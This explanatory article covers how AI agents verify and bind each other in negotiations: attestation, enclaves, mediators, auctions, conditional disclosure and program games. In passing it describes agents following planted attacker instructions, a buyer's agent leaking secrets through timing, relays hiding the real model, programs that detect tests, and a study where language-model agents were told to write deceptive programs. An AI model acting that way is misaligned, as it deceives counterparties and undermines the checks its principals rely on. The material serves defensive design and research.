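An attested build lets the courier firm check which software an agent is running without repeating the agent's computation. The developer publishes source code that always compiles to exactly the same file. The courier firm compiles it, hashes the file and compares the result with the hash signed by the enclave's hardware. For a language-model agent, the hash must also cover the model's weights and the software that runs them. Cai and colleagues found that running an 8-billion-parameter model in an enclave reduced its throughput by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. They thought the main obstacle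 was persuading providers to offer attestation.

### The false copy

The bakery may give the courier firm a copy of an agent written only for inspection, then use a different agent to send the messages. A credential doesn't rule this out. Zhou points out that an agent with a valid certificate can run any model and sign the output. The same problem arises whenever agents cooperate because they have read each other's code.

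To answer it, the bakery has to tie the copy to the agent that acts. There are several ways to do this:

- The enclave can create a signing key that never leaves it, and the hardware can attest to the program and the key together. The courier firm then accepts only messages signed with that key.
- A neutral host can run the copy that the firm inspected, and the bakery can agree in advance to be bound by whatever that copy signs. It then doesn't matter what else the bakery runs.
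- The bakery can publish a cryptographic commitment to its agent and post a bond. An auditor later repeats a random sample of the agent's decisions, and the bakery forfeits the bond if they don't match.

Even when an agent is bound to an enclave, the attested program could be a relay that passes every message to a different model outside the enclave and signs the reply. The firm therefore has to check what the program can connect to, as well as how it makes decisions.

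The bakery could also use a second agent to approach the courier firm's customers after the inspected agent has promised not to. A promise meant to bind the bakery therefore needs the bakery's own signature.

### Privacy and responsibility

A stable identity lets other parties connect an agent's dealings. If the bakery's agent uses one key to ask about a van, a business loan and a larger garage, the three counterparties could together work out that the bakery is planning a delivery service. Hiding fields doesn't prevent this if the agent shows the same signed list of hashes each time, because the counterparties can match the lists. A record of these dealings on a public blockchain may also be permanent.

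Often a counterpart doesn't need a name. Under *AAuth-Headers* (2026), another individual draft submitted to the IETF, a server can ask an agent for a verified identity or only for a pseudonym, in which case the agent signs its request to show that it holds a certain key. An agent could use a different key with every counterpart, but it would then have no shared reputation, and a Sybil attacker could do the same. A reasonable compromise is for an issuer to verify each principal once and give it a single pseudonym per marketplace. Principals can then build a record in one marketplace without being recognisable elsewhere. The issuer could still name them after a fraud, so they have to trust it with their identities.

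Even a full and correct identification of the other side doesn't show that its claims are true or its intentions good. A verified seller can misdescribe a van, and an authorised agent that has followed an attacker's planted instructions still produces valid signatures. Identification gives the bakery someone to sue, rate or collect a bond from. This helps little if the seller is a company registered last week with no assets, so the bakery should also check what the seller stands to lose.

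## Giving private information to an intermediary or a sealed program

Even if the courier firm and the bakery know whom they are dealing with, they may not want to show each other what they know. Each can instead report privately to a mediator, a third party or program that then recommends, decides or releases something by known rules. Most of the theory assumes that the mediator is honest. Using a program sealed in an enclave as the mediator is an attempt to guarantee that honesty.

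### What an honest mediator can achieve

In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) works through a sale arranged by a mediator. The object is equally likely to be worth $0 or $80 to the seller, and $20 or $100 to the buyer. Each side knows only its own value. A sale would benefit both unless the seller's value is $80 and the buyer's is $20.

Suppose the mediator proposes every worthwhile sale at the midpoint of the two reported values. If the buyer is honest, a seller with a value of $0 who reports it honestly will sell at either $10 or $50, for an average profit of $30. If the same seller claims a value of $80, it will sell only half the time, but at $90, for an average profit of $45, so it will lie.

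The mediator can remove this temptation by sometimes refusing a sale. If both sides report being eager (the seller at $0 and the buyer at $100), they trade at $50. If only one side is eager, they trade with probability 5/6, at a price that gives the eager side a profit of $20 and the other side nothing. A seller with a value of $0 then expects a profit of $33.33 whether it is honest or claims $80, so it has no reason to lie. But the mediator blocks a worthwhile sale in 1/12 of all meetings, and Myerson shows that no incentive-compatible plan blocks fewer. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem covers every possible set of rules, including those run by an honest mediator.

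The mediator must also keep each report confidential until it has both. If the seller learned that the buyer had reported $100, it would earn an average of $66.67 by claiming $80, compared with $50 by reporting honestly.

In Myerson's example, both sides accept any recommendation that doesn't leave them worse off. More generally, in a communication equilibrium, everyone does best by reporting honestly to the mediator and then following its advice. By the revelation principle, a mediator can reproduce any equilibrium outcome the parties could reach by talking to each other. The mediator can sometimes do better because it can use what one side reports without fully revealing that information to the other.

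Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020), in *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, tested this advantage with a game in which two parties dispute a prize worth 1. Suppose each is equally likely to be strong or weak and knows only its own strength. A fight shrinks the prize to 0.7. A strong party takes all of that from a weak one, and equally matched parties share it. A strong party that knows nothing about its opponent expects 0.525 from fighting, so it refuses an even split. For these numbers, the best plan for the mediator works out as follows:

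- If both parties report that they are weak, it recommends an even split.
- If one is strong and one is weak, it recommends 0.7 for the strong party and 0.3 for the weak one with probability 5/8, and an even split otherwise.
- If both are strong, it recommends an even split half the time and otherwise refuses to mediate, so they fight.

A strong party that receives a recommendation to split evenly can't tell how strong its opponent is. The chance that the opponent is also strong is 4/7, which lowers the expected payoff from fighting to exactly 0.5, so the strong party accepts. The refusals keep weak parties from claiming to be strong. Under this plan, one dispute in eight ends in a fight, compared with at least one in five if the recommendations always revealed the opponent's strength.

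In the laboratory, people played this kind of game either by messaging each other or through a computer that ran the best plan. They were more honest with the computer, but they didn't reach peace more often. Casella and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that the plan works only if everyone is completely truthful. If even a few weak parties claim to be strong, a strong party offered an even split expects more than 0.5 from fighting and should refuse. A designer could allow for some lies by recommending even splits to unequal parties less often, but the mediator would then have to refuse more cases. Erdogan and colleagues' language-model mediator didn't face this problem because the experimenters gave it everyone's true values.

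A mediator may also need reports that nobody can ever check, such as two inspectors' opinions of how a van drives. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the mediator pays each inspector according to how well their report predicts the other's. Suppose 90% of vans are good, and each inspector independently judges a van correctly 80% of the time. An inspector who thinks a van is bad still expects the other to call it good with probability 0.62, so paying the same amount for any agreement would encourage the inspector to say "good" falsely. Paying $10 for agreement on "good" and $20 for agreement on "bad" corrects this. An inspector who thinks the van is bad then expects $7.69 for saying so and $6.15 for saying "good", while one who thinks it is good expects $7.84 for saying so and $4.32 for saying "bad". However, two inspectors who always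 say "bad" would earn $20 each every time. Copies of the same language model might easily settle on such an answer, and they may also make the same mistakes, so it would help to include some vans whose quality the mediator already knows.

### When the mediator cheats

Suppose the courier firm sells its van through a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder always does best to bid its true value, because its bid affects only whether it wins, not what it pays. The bakery bids $6,000 and the next bid is $4,500. The auctioneer can tell the bakery that the next bid was $5,900, and the bakery cannot check this.

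Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules in a way that no single bidder would detect. They consider auctions that maximize the seller's revenue, charge only the winner, and have bidders whose values are independent draws from the same distribution. Such an auction can have any two of these properties, but not all three:

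| Auction | One round of sealed bids | Honest bidding is always best | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner pays the second-highest bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winner pays its own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Price rises until one bidder is left | No | Yes | Yes |

The rising-price auction is credible even if the auctioneer speaks to each bidder privately. An auctioneer who invents a rival bid to push up the price might drive out the last real bidder, and with the right minimum price, that risk outweighs the possible gain. Akbarpour and Li describe a simpler way to cheat in a private sale, where a middleman who passes a seller's price to a buyer for a 10% commission can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

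*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if the seller's own cost is private, even the best auction in which winners pay their own bids is no longer credible, although the rising-price auction still can be. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes newer designs that have all three properties for some distributions of bidders' values. These build on the deferred revelation auction, in which bidders publish cryptographic commitments to their bids, backed by deposits, before anyone reveals a bid. The auctioneer must therefore choose any fake bids without seeing the real ones, and it loses a deposit for each fake bid it later hides.

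Another solution is to run the auction as a program in an enclave. Bidders can check the program's rules beforehand, and the machine's owner can neither read the bids nor change the price. The owner can still bid under another name, but only without seeing the other bids.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

A mediator can compare two bids without judging whether either is wise. Helping someone sell information is harder, because the buyer needs to know what it is worth. Suppose the courier firm has invented a better way to plan delivery routes and offers it to the bakery. The bakery can't value the method without seeing it, but once it has seen the method, it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem, now called Arrow's disclosure paradox, in 1962.

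The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement, but to enforce it the courier firm would have to notice that the bakery was using the method and then prove it in court. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1,600 start-ups seeking investment, which found that many deals never happened because founders feared that investors would copy their inventions.

Zero-knowledge proofs help only if the buyer knows which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who sees proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline, buys it expecting a forklift and receives an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much, even without details. During the Second World War, proof that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes.

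The seller needs a buyer who can look at the information and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of this idea, in which agents bought passages from 725 research papers to answer questions. A buyer's agent posted a question and a budget, and sellers' agents replied with priced passages that the buyer's agent could read in full. It bought the passages it wanted, and the simulator erased the rest from its memory. In a comparison condition, the buyer's agent saw only the titles of the paper and section before deciding.

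Each question had one passage certain to answer it. When agents could read before buying, GPT-4 bought only that passage 17% more often, Llama 2 18% more often and GPT-3.5 5% more often. Much of Llama 2's improvement came from no longer buying other passages along with the right one. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated Llama 2's answers better for the same spending. Without inspection, Llama 2's answers stopped improving after it had spent about $50 in simulated money.

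These results show that inspection helps a buyer choose. The simulator controlled every agent's memory, so the experiment didn't test whether a seller could rely on the buyer to forget. Sellers also couldn't change their prices or choose passages strategically.

That last restriction matters because a buyer who has read everything on offer may still lack context the seller left out. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026), in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, give an example in which a buyer must forecast an event with a 10% chance of happening. The seller knows one fact that raises the chance to 40% and a second that lowers it to 20%. The buyer reads whatever the seller offers and pays according to how much it seems to improve the forecast. Forecasts are scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happens. On this measure, the first fact alone appears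 to be worth 0.31 and the two together only 0.04. The seller therefore earns about seven times as much by leaving out the second fact, even though everything it shows is true.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose that before paying for a piece of information, the buyer's agent should also be able to ask other sellers for anything that would change its value. The agent could inspect their offers in turn and keep whatever it bought while deciding whether to make the original purchase. They prove that an ideally rational buyer would choose this protocol in advance over any other that lets it use only the information it pays for. The protocol works only if someone else has the relevant information and offers it, so it would do little for a bakery buying a method that only the courier firm understands.

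### Bargaining inside an enclave

Stephenson and colleagues replace the simulator's control over memory with an enclave. In their model, a seller has an idea worth between 0 and 1 if the buyer invests in it. Suppose the courier firm's method is worth 0.8 to the firm and the bakery together, but only 0.4 if the firm develops it alone. Without protection, the bakery could use anything it saw and not pay, so the firm shows it nothing and develops the method alone. The firm earns 0.4 and the bakery gets 0.

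With the enclave, the negotiation goes as follows:

1. The bakery gives its agent a maximum budget, and the courier firm gives its agent the method. Both agents run inside the enclave.
2. The firm's agent shows the method to the bakery's agent, which works out what it is worth.
3. The agents bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the method to the bakery and the payment to the firm.
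5. If either agent declines or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

The model assumes the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, which here means they evenly split whatever a deal adds. A deal creates 0.8, and the firm could have had 0.4 without it, so they split the other 0.4. The firm gets 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is also the price, and the bakery gets 0.2. The firm has no reason to hold anything back, because the price rises with the value the bakery's agent can see.

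This outcome is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because the agents in the model have no private valuations when they bargain. Both can read the method and tell what it is worth, and both know what the firm could earn alone. If the bakery had a private use for the method, or if only the firm knew its alternatives, the agents would have the same reasons to exaggerate inside the enclave as outside it.

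The agents may also make mistakes. Stephenson and colleagues consider a buyer's agent that misses the correct price by a random amount, up to some maximum in either direction. The seller's agent rejects every underpayment, so half the deals fail. A budget equal to the highest price the buyer should ever pay limits overpayments. If the seller's share is 60%, the buyer gains on average when the maximum error is below 0.6 with a budget, or below 0.4 without one. In the example above, the seller's share is 75%, and the same calculation gives limits of only about 0.29 and 0.25. The average idea is worth 0.5, so a careless agent could easily lose money for its principal even with a budget.

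The bakery writes the buyer's agent, so it could also program the agent to leak the idea on purpose. For example, the agent could end the talks immediately if the method needs live traffic data and wait ten minutes if it doesn't. The timing of the failure would then reveal part of the method. To prevent this, the enclave should announce a failure only at a fixed time, and the courier firm should check what else the bakery's agent can send out.

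### How attestation works

The courier firm has to know that it is sending its method to the program it has read and not to an ordinary computer at the bakery. A typical attestation works like this:

1. As the program loads, the processor computes a hash of it, which engineers call the measurement.
2. The program creates a pair of keys inside the enclave and keeps the private one there.
3. The processor signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key, its own firmware version and a fresh random number from the courier firm. It signs with a key that the chip's maker has certified.
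4. The firm checks the signature and the maker's certificate, compares the measurement with the hash of the program it has read, and rejects outdated firmware.
5. The firm encrypts its method with the public key, so that only the program in the enclave can read it.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists Intel's SGX and TDX, AMD's SEV and ARM's TrustZone as hardware that can run sealed programs. It also cites a benchmark in which language models ran less than 7% slower in a protected mode on Nvidia's Hopper processors, so speed is rarely a reason to avoid this approach.

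A valid attestation doesn't stop a badly written program from giving away the secret. Even a well-written program can leak it through side channels, which are physical traces of a computation, such as how long it takes or which parts of memory it uses. Schlegel and Sun cite attacks that used such traces to extract secrets from enclaves. A programmer can disguise a program's pattern of memory use, but this makes the program slower.

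The machine's owner also controls its power and storage, so the owner could save the enclave's encrypted data before a negotiation and restore it afterward, bringing back a method that the program had deleted. The program needs a counter or key outside the owner's control to tell whether its data is out of date.

In October 2025, academic teams published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that used physical access to a server's memory to defeat enclaves from Intel and AMD. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can attest that a program is running in an enclave when it is running on an ordinary computer, where the attacker can read everything. Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to withstand this kind of physical attack.

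That reply leaves the problem to the people who choose where the enclave runs. The courier firm shouldn't send its method to an enclave in the bakery's own server room, however good the attestation looks. A machine at a large cloud provider is safer, because neither side can easily reach it. Stephenson and colleagues recommend adding "proof of cloud", evidence that the machine is in such a provider's data centre.

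### How valuable a secret enclaves can protect

The provider itself could also steal the secret. Stephenson and colleagues therefore split the secret among enclaves run by different providers, so that at least k providers must collude to recover it. Suppose each provider's breach has an independent chance p of being detected, one detection exposes the whole group, and each member then incurs a penalty C.

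The group escapes with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. If the secret is worth V and the members share it equally, each expects to gain (1 − p)ᵏV/k and to lose (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C. Theft isn't profitable if the expected gain is no larger than the expected loss, that is, if V is at most k(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)C/(1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of detecting each breach | Largest safe secret, one enclave | Largest safe secret, three enclaves |
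|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1C | 21C |
| 10% | 0.11C | 1.1C |
| 0.5% | 0.005C | 0.05C |

(The paper's main text introduces this limit with an inequality that uses pᵏ as the chance of detection. That is the chance of detecting every breach, and it would give a limit of only 0.43C for three enclaves at 50%. The paper's final formula and its appendix use the chance of detecting at least one, as here.)

The appendix estimates the limit for real cloud services. It assumes that the chance of detection is 0.5%, that three of five providers must collude, and that larger conspiracies are much easier to spot. It sets C at $7.5 billion, a fifth of the estimated value of all future profits from confidential computing. The most valuable secret that would be safe is then worth 0.138C, or about $1 billion. If three coordinated breaches were no easier to spot than three separate ones, the limit would fall to about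 $340 million.

Even this lower figure is probably too generous, because a dishonest employee who copies a secret doesn't stand to lose $7.5 billion. Splitting the secret among providers helps little if they all use the same chips, since one flaw could open every enclave. The formula is more useful for comparing arrangements than for deciding whether a particular secret is safe, and it shows how much depends on detection.

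### Forgetting as a commitment

An enclave that deletes an idea after failed talks is one way to commit to forgetting. Schlegel and Sun explore other uses for such a commitment by imagining a pill that erases chosen memories and leaves proof that the person took it. Their examples include a general who inspects an enemy's secret weapons, negotiates with that knowledge and then forgets it. This would address one of Fearon's explanations for war, that a state can't prove its strength without helping its enemy prepare.

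Forgetting can also commit a shop not to charge customers more because they bought before. Suppose a shop's agent sells to the same customer today and tomorrow. The product is worth the same amount to the customer each day. The shop doesn't know this amount, which is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. If the agent remembers today's sale, it can charge more tomorrow to a customer who bought today. The customer expects this and is more reluctant to buy today. In equilibrium, the agent charges $3 today, then $6 tomorrow if the customer bought and $3 if not, and only customers who value the product at $6 or more buy today. The shop earns $4.50 on average over the two days. If its agent forgets the customer overnight, it charges $5 each day and the shop earns $5 on average.

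When the agent forgets, however, the customer's average gain falls from $3.25 to $2.50, and the total gain from trade falls from $7.75 to $7.50. Privacy rules that make a shop's agent forget its customers may therefore benefit the shop.

Forgetting can also be a bargaining tactic. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer and a carpet seller who each hold out, hoping the other will believe they never give in. If the buyer visibly forgets how long they have been haggling, the seller can't wear the buyer down by waiting. In the equilibrium Schlegel and Sun construct, the seller accepts the buyer's low offer. So a principal should ask who benefits before agreeing that either side's agent will forget something.

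### Whether agents use the protection

The NDAI model assumes that the seller's agent discloses everything once disclosure is safe. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models behave this way. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, they had noticed that models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under NDAI rules.

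In the main experiment, ten models each played a seller's agent replying to a buyer's question about an invention. Bottazzi and Park tested each model on ten inventions under four conditions and ran every combination five times, for a total of 2,000 runs. In two of the conditions, the agent had the result of a tool that was supposed to check the enclave's attestation. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the ten models, also scored how much of the invention each reply disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

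| What the agent was told | Mean disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

An unsupported claim raised disclosure by 0.142, while a successful check added only 0.023 on average. The effect of a successful check varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.237 to 0.640, and GPT-5.2 hardly changed. Three models disclosed less when the check passed, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which fell from 0.569 to 0.163. When the check failed, all ten models disclosed 40% to 99% less than they had with the claim alone.

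Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise signs of danger but can't reliably verify safety. The experiment used a tool result of true or false in place of an enclave and real attestation, so the models had nothing they could verify. An agent learns about its surroundings only through the text it receives, and anyone who controls that text can fake a successful check as easily as a claim. Some of the models that stayed guarded may therefore have been right. The scores also measure willingness to disclose in a single reply, which may depend on a model's negotiating style as well as on how safe it thinks it is.

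A designer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement here. The courier firm's own software, running outside the enclave, should check the attestation and send the method to the agent only if the check passes. The firm can then instruct the agent to tell the bakery's agent everything relevant. It should test whether the agent does so, because replies in this experiment disclosed less than half of the invention on average, even when the check succeeded.

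## Committing to conduct before information is revealed

An enclave can stop an agent from passing on what it has read, but it can't control what the agent's principal does next. The courier firm may not mind if the bakery reads its trip records, as long as the bakery doesn't approach the customers named in them. Before showing the bakery anything, the firm therefore needs the bakery's binding promise not to approach those customers.

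### How giving up options can help

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1956 that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of its options. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) credits Schelling with the ideas that an irreversible commitment can serve as a threat and that the most useful commitments are often conditional.

Suppose the courier firm and the bakery know each other's limits of $4,000 and $6,000 and would normally settle at $5,000. Before they talk, the bakery signs a contract with a third party, under which it owes a fine of $3,000 if it pays more than $4,200 for the van. The bakery can no longer gain from buying at a higher price, so the firm has to choose between selling at $4,200 and not selling. It sells, and the bakery saves $800.

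This works only if the firm observes the commitment, the bakery can't reverse it, and the bakery makes it in time. If the firm doesn't know about the contract, it may hold out for $5,000, and the bakery then loses a deal that would have benefited it. The contract may also be reversible. If the firm holds out for $5,000, the bakery would gladly pay the third party $100 to cancel the contract, and the third party would agree because it would otherwise get nothing. A firm that foresees this can ignore the contract. And if the firm has already bound itself to refuse anything below $5,800, the bakery's contract only prevents a sale.

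An unconditional promise isn't always enough to secure cooperation. In one prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If one agent binds itself to cooperate, the other can defect and get 3 instead of 2. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) notes that no one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. Each agent has to make its promise conditional on the other's, which usually requires revealing its strategy or source code, and that may be impractical.

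### Escrow and outside reports

Escrow makes a conditional promise hard to break. The bakery deposits $5,000 with an escrow agent, which pays the courier firm if the van arrives by Friday and otherwise returns the money. A smart contract replaces the agent with a program on a blockchain, which holds the deposit and releases it only according to its own rules. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, suggest that smart contracts could also carry out one party's transaction depending on what another party's contract commits that other party to do.

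A smart contract can check that the deposit was paid, but it depends on an oracle, a person or service that reports outside facts, to establish whether the van arrived. If the oracle falsely reports that the van never came, the bakery keeps both the van and the $5,000, so it could offer the oracle a bribe of almost $5,000. An oracle that would lose less than that by lying isn't safe. Taking the majority of three oracles helps against honest mistakes. If each is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time. It helps less if all three read the same tracking device, and a cheat needs to bribe only two of them. An irreversible contract will also carry out a mistaken report unless it leaves time for an appeal.

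Some promises can't be checked even afterwards. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that are "ex post verifiable", meaning that the other parties or an outside observer can tell from what happened whether someone broke them. They consider this close to necessary for any outside enforcement. If the bakery promises not to call the courier firm's customers, those customers can report a call. But if it promises not to let the trip records influence its own delivery prices, nobody can tell whether they did, so there is little point in attaching a deposit to that promise.

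### A war that conditional disclosure prevents

Commitment and disclosure together can solve a problem that neither solves alone. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) shows this with two countries on the verge of war over a territory worth 1. The challenger proposes a split, and the defender accepts it or fights. Only the defender knows whether its army is strong or weak.

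Suppose the defender wins a war with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, each side loses 0.1 by fighting, and the chance that the defender is strong is 0.3. Fighting is then worth 0.6 to a strong defender and 0.2 to a weak one. If the challenger offers 0.6, both types accept and the challenger keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, a weak defender accepts and the challenger keeps 0.8, but a strong defender fights and the challenger gets 0.2 on average. The lower offer is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 to the challenger, so it offers 0.2 and accepts a 30% chance of war. It would do the same whenever the chance of facing a strong defender was below 2/3.

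A strong defender could try to avoid the war by letting inspectors in, but it refuses because inspectors who measured its army's strength would also find the army's weak point. The weak point is in one of two places, and the challenger won't attack on a guess because it would lose more from a failed attack than it would gain from a successful one. After an inspection, the challenger could offer the strong defender 0.6, the least that defender would accept, and then attack the weak point, reducing the defender's payoff by 0.15 to 0.45. That is less than the defender gets by fighting, and so is the 0.55 it would be left with after an offer of 0.7. A weak defender has no reason to allow an inspection either, so the challenger learns nothing from a refusal and the usual unravelling never starts.

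Now suppose the defender can use a device that opens the army to inspection only after the challenger has bound itself not to attack the weak point and to split the territory 0.3/0.7 with a strong defender. A weak defender still gets 0.2.

| Arrangement | Challenger's average | Weak defender | Strong defender | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer of 0.2, no inspection | 0.62 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 30% |
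| Offer of 0.6, no inspection | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Conditional disclosure | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0% |

The challenger and the strong defender each get 0.1 more than they would from a war. The challenger gives up attacking the weak point, but that attack would not have been profitable without the inspection. The courier firm could use the same arrangement for its trip records. It would release them only to an agent whose principal has posted a deposit, which the principal forfeits if it approaches the firm's customers.

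### The folk theorem

DiGiovanni and Clifton generalize the example. In their commitment games, each player learns its type and then submits a device. The device reads the other players' devices and decides to whom it will disclose the player's type and what action it will take. Their main result is a folk theorem, the usual name for a proof that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. It holds that a set of payoffs can arise in equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

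- It is feasible, meaning that some joint plan of action produces it. The plan may depend on everyone's types and on a shared random draw.
- It is interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their worst to it without telling it their types.

The proof constructs devices that enforce any such plan:

1. The players choose a target plan, and each submits the device that the plan assigns to it.
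2. If every device is the assigned one, all of them disclose their players' types to one another and carry out the plan.
3. If one player submits something else, the remaining devices disclose nothing to that player. They share their types among themselves and choose the actions that hold the deviator to its minimum.

A player that deviates therefore expects at most its minimum, and the plan gives it at least that much. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a player less than it could secure for itself. Each device checks which device the other player submitted, not what that device has decided, so the two don't get stuck waiting for each other to disclose first.

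Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem in 2013 for devices that can't verify types. A weak defender could then submit the right device and report that it was strong. Forges's theorem therefore has a third condition, that the plan be incentive compatible. In the war example, this condition rules out guaranteed peace. Without verification, a plan that always avoids war has to give both types the same average share, or one would imitate the other. That share must be at least 0.6 to satisfy a strong defender, which leaves the challenger at most 0.4. But the challenger can get 0.48 on average by fighting every time, so it would refuse.

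DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop the condition because, in their games, a disclosure always shows the true type. A player can refuse to disclose, but the other players' devices treat that as a deviation and punish it. For the same reason, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. If the courier firm and the bakery could both prove their price limits, they could commit to trading at the midpoint whenever a worthwhile deal existed.

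### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can serve as the abstract devices in the folk theorem. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz described a game in which each principal submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both principals submit it, each gets 2. A principal that switches to any other program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This kind of stable outcome is called a program equilibrium.

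Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it compares text. If two companies write the same policy but one adds a comment or renames a variable, their programs defect against each other. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program whose choice depends on the other program's behaviour. With a small probability it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Two such programs start a chain of simulations, which ends when one program in the chain cooperates unconditionally. Every program before it then copies that cooperation. If the probability is 5%, the chain is 20 programs long on average. A program that always defects gets an average of 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10 against Oesterheld's program, well below the 2 from cooperating.

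Another solution is to search for a proof. DupocBot, which Andrew Critch and colleagues described in 2022, defects unless it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "this statement is true if it has a proof", it can also prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both copies cooperate. If it has a short proof, both copies will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate.

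Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, checked this result by computer and solved an open problem about the reverse program, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. DupocBot always defects against this program, even though the program always cooperates with it. It is therefore safer for a program to defect when its proof search fails. In a set of eight programs, mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but every simulated population became fully cooperative when the more successful programs spread. The share of populations that did so falls to 95.9% if they assumed the wrong answer to an open question about the length of certain proofs.

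Duclaux and colleagues also proved a limit on all such schemes. If each principal could replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other side, reading programs would not change the stable outcomes of the ordinary game. The code shown must therefore be the code that runs, and testing a program provides no protection if the program can distinguish a test from a real deal.

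DiGiovanni and Clifton extended Oesterheld's program to private information. Their program checks whether the other programs disclose their types and follow the plan. With a small probability, it discloses and cooperates regardless of what the others do, and a shared random signal makes all copies do so at the same moment. If that probability is 1%, a deviator gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game. Because the code itself may contain the private information, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents read each other inside a sealed environment that releases only their decisions.

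### Language models in program games

Language models can write and read programs, so they could play these games without a programmer. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand other players' programs. They took 239 published strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84.2% after they replaced every name with meaningless text. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. The test covers only one very simple opponent, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the models would predict another program's reaction to their own program.

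Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had Kimi K2 agents write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid. Over ten rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception wherever it helped.

The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but these did not earn them much more than their opponents earned. The programs also read the opponent's code less after the first round and relied more on the history of play. In a simulation where successful types of agent spread, the plain payoff maximizers took over the population in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of either cooperative or deceptive agents was stable. Making code visible therefore did not ensure that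 honest agents won. The study used one model for all the agents and two well-known kinds of game, and did not have agents prove anything about each other's code.

### How much the folk theorem assumes

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their theorem an idealized standard that neither today's institutions nor today's AI systems are transparent enough to meet. Some of the theorem's assumptions matter more than others.

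Verifying each party's type, or private information, is the hardest requirement to meet. A negotiator's price limit can't be measured the way an army's strength can, so much of the obstacle that Myerson and Satterthwaite described remains.

The theorem also assumes a common prior, meaning that all players start from the same probabilities for one another's types. The war example barely depends on this, because the agreement gives the challenger more than war would against either type. But if a strong defender demanded 0.85, the challenger would get 0.15 against a strong defender, less than the 0.2 it expects from war, and 0.8 instead of 0.6 against a weak one. This would still be better on average than always fighting if the challenger thought there was a 30% chance that the defender was strong, but not if it thought the chance was 90%. A designer who doesn't know what the parties believe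 should therefore look for terms that benefit each of them in every case.

In the theorem, all players submit their devices at the same time. If the challenger could commit first, it could refuse to give a strong defender more than 0.6, and the defender could do no better than accept. A defender that committed first could likewise demand 0.8. Whoever commits first therefore gets the whole 0.2 gained by avoiding war.

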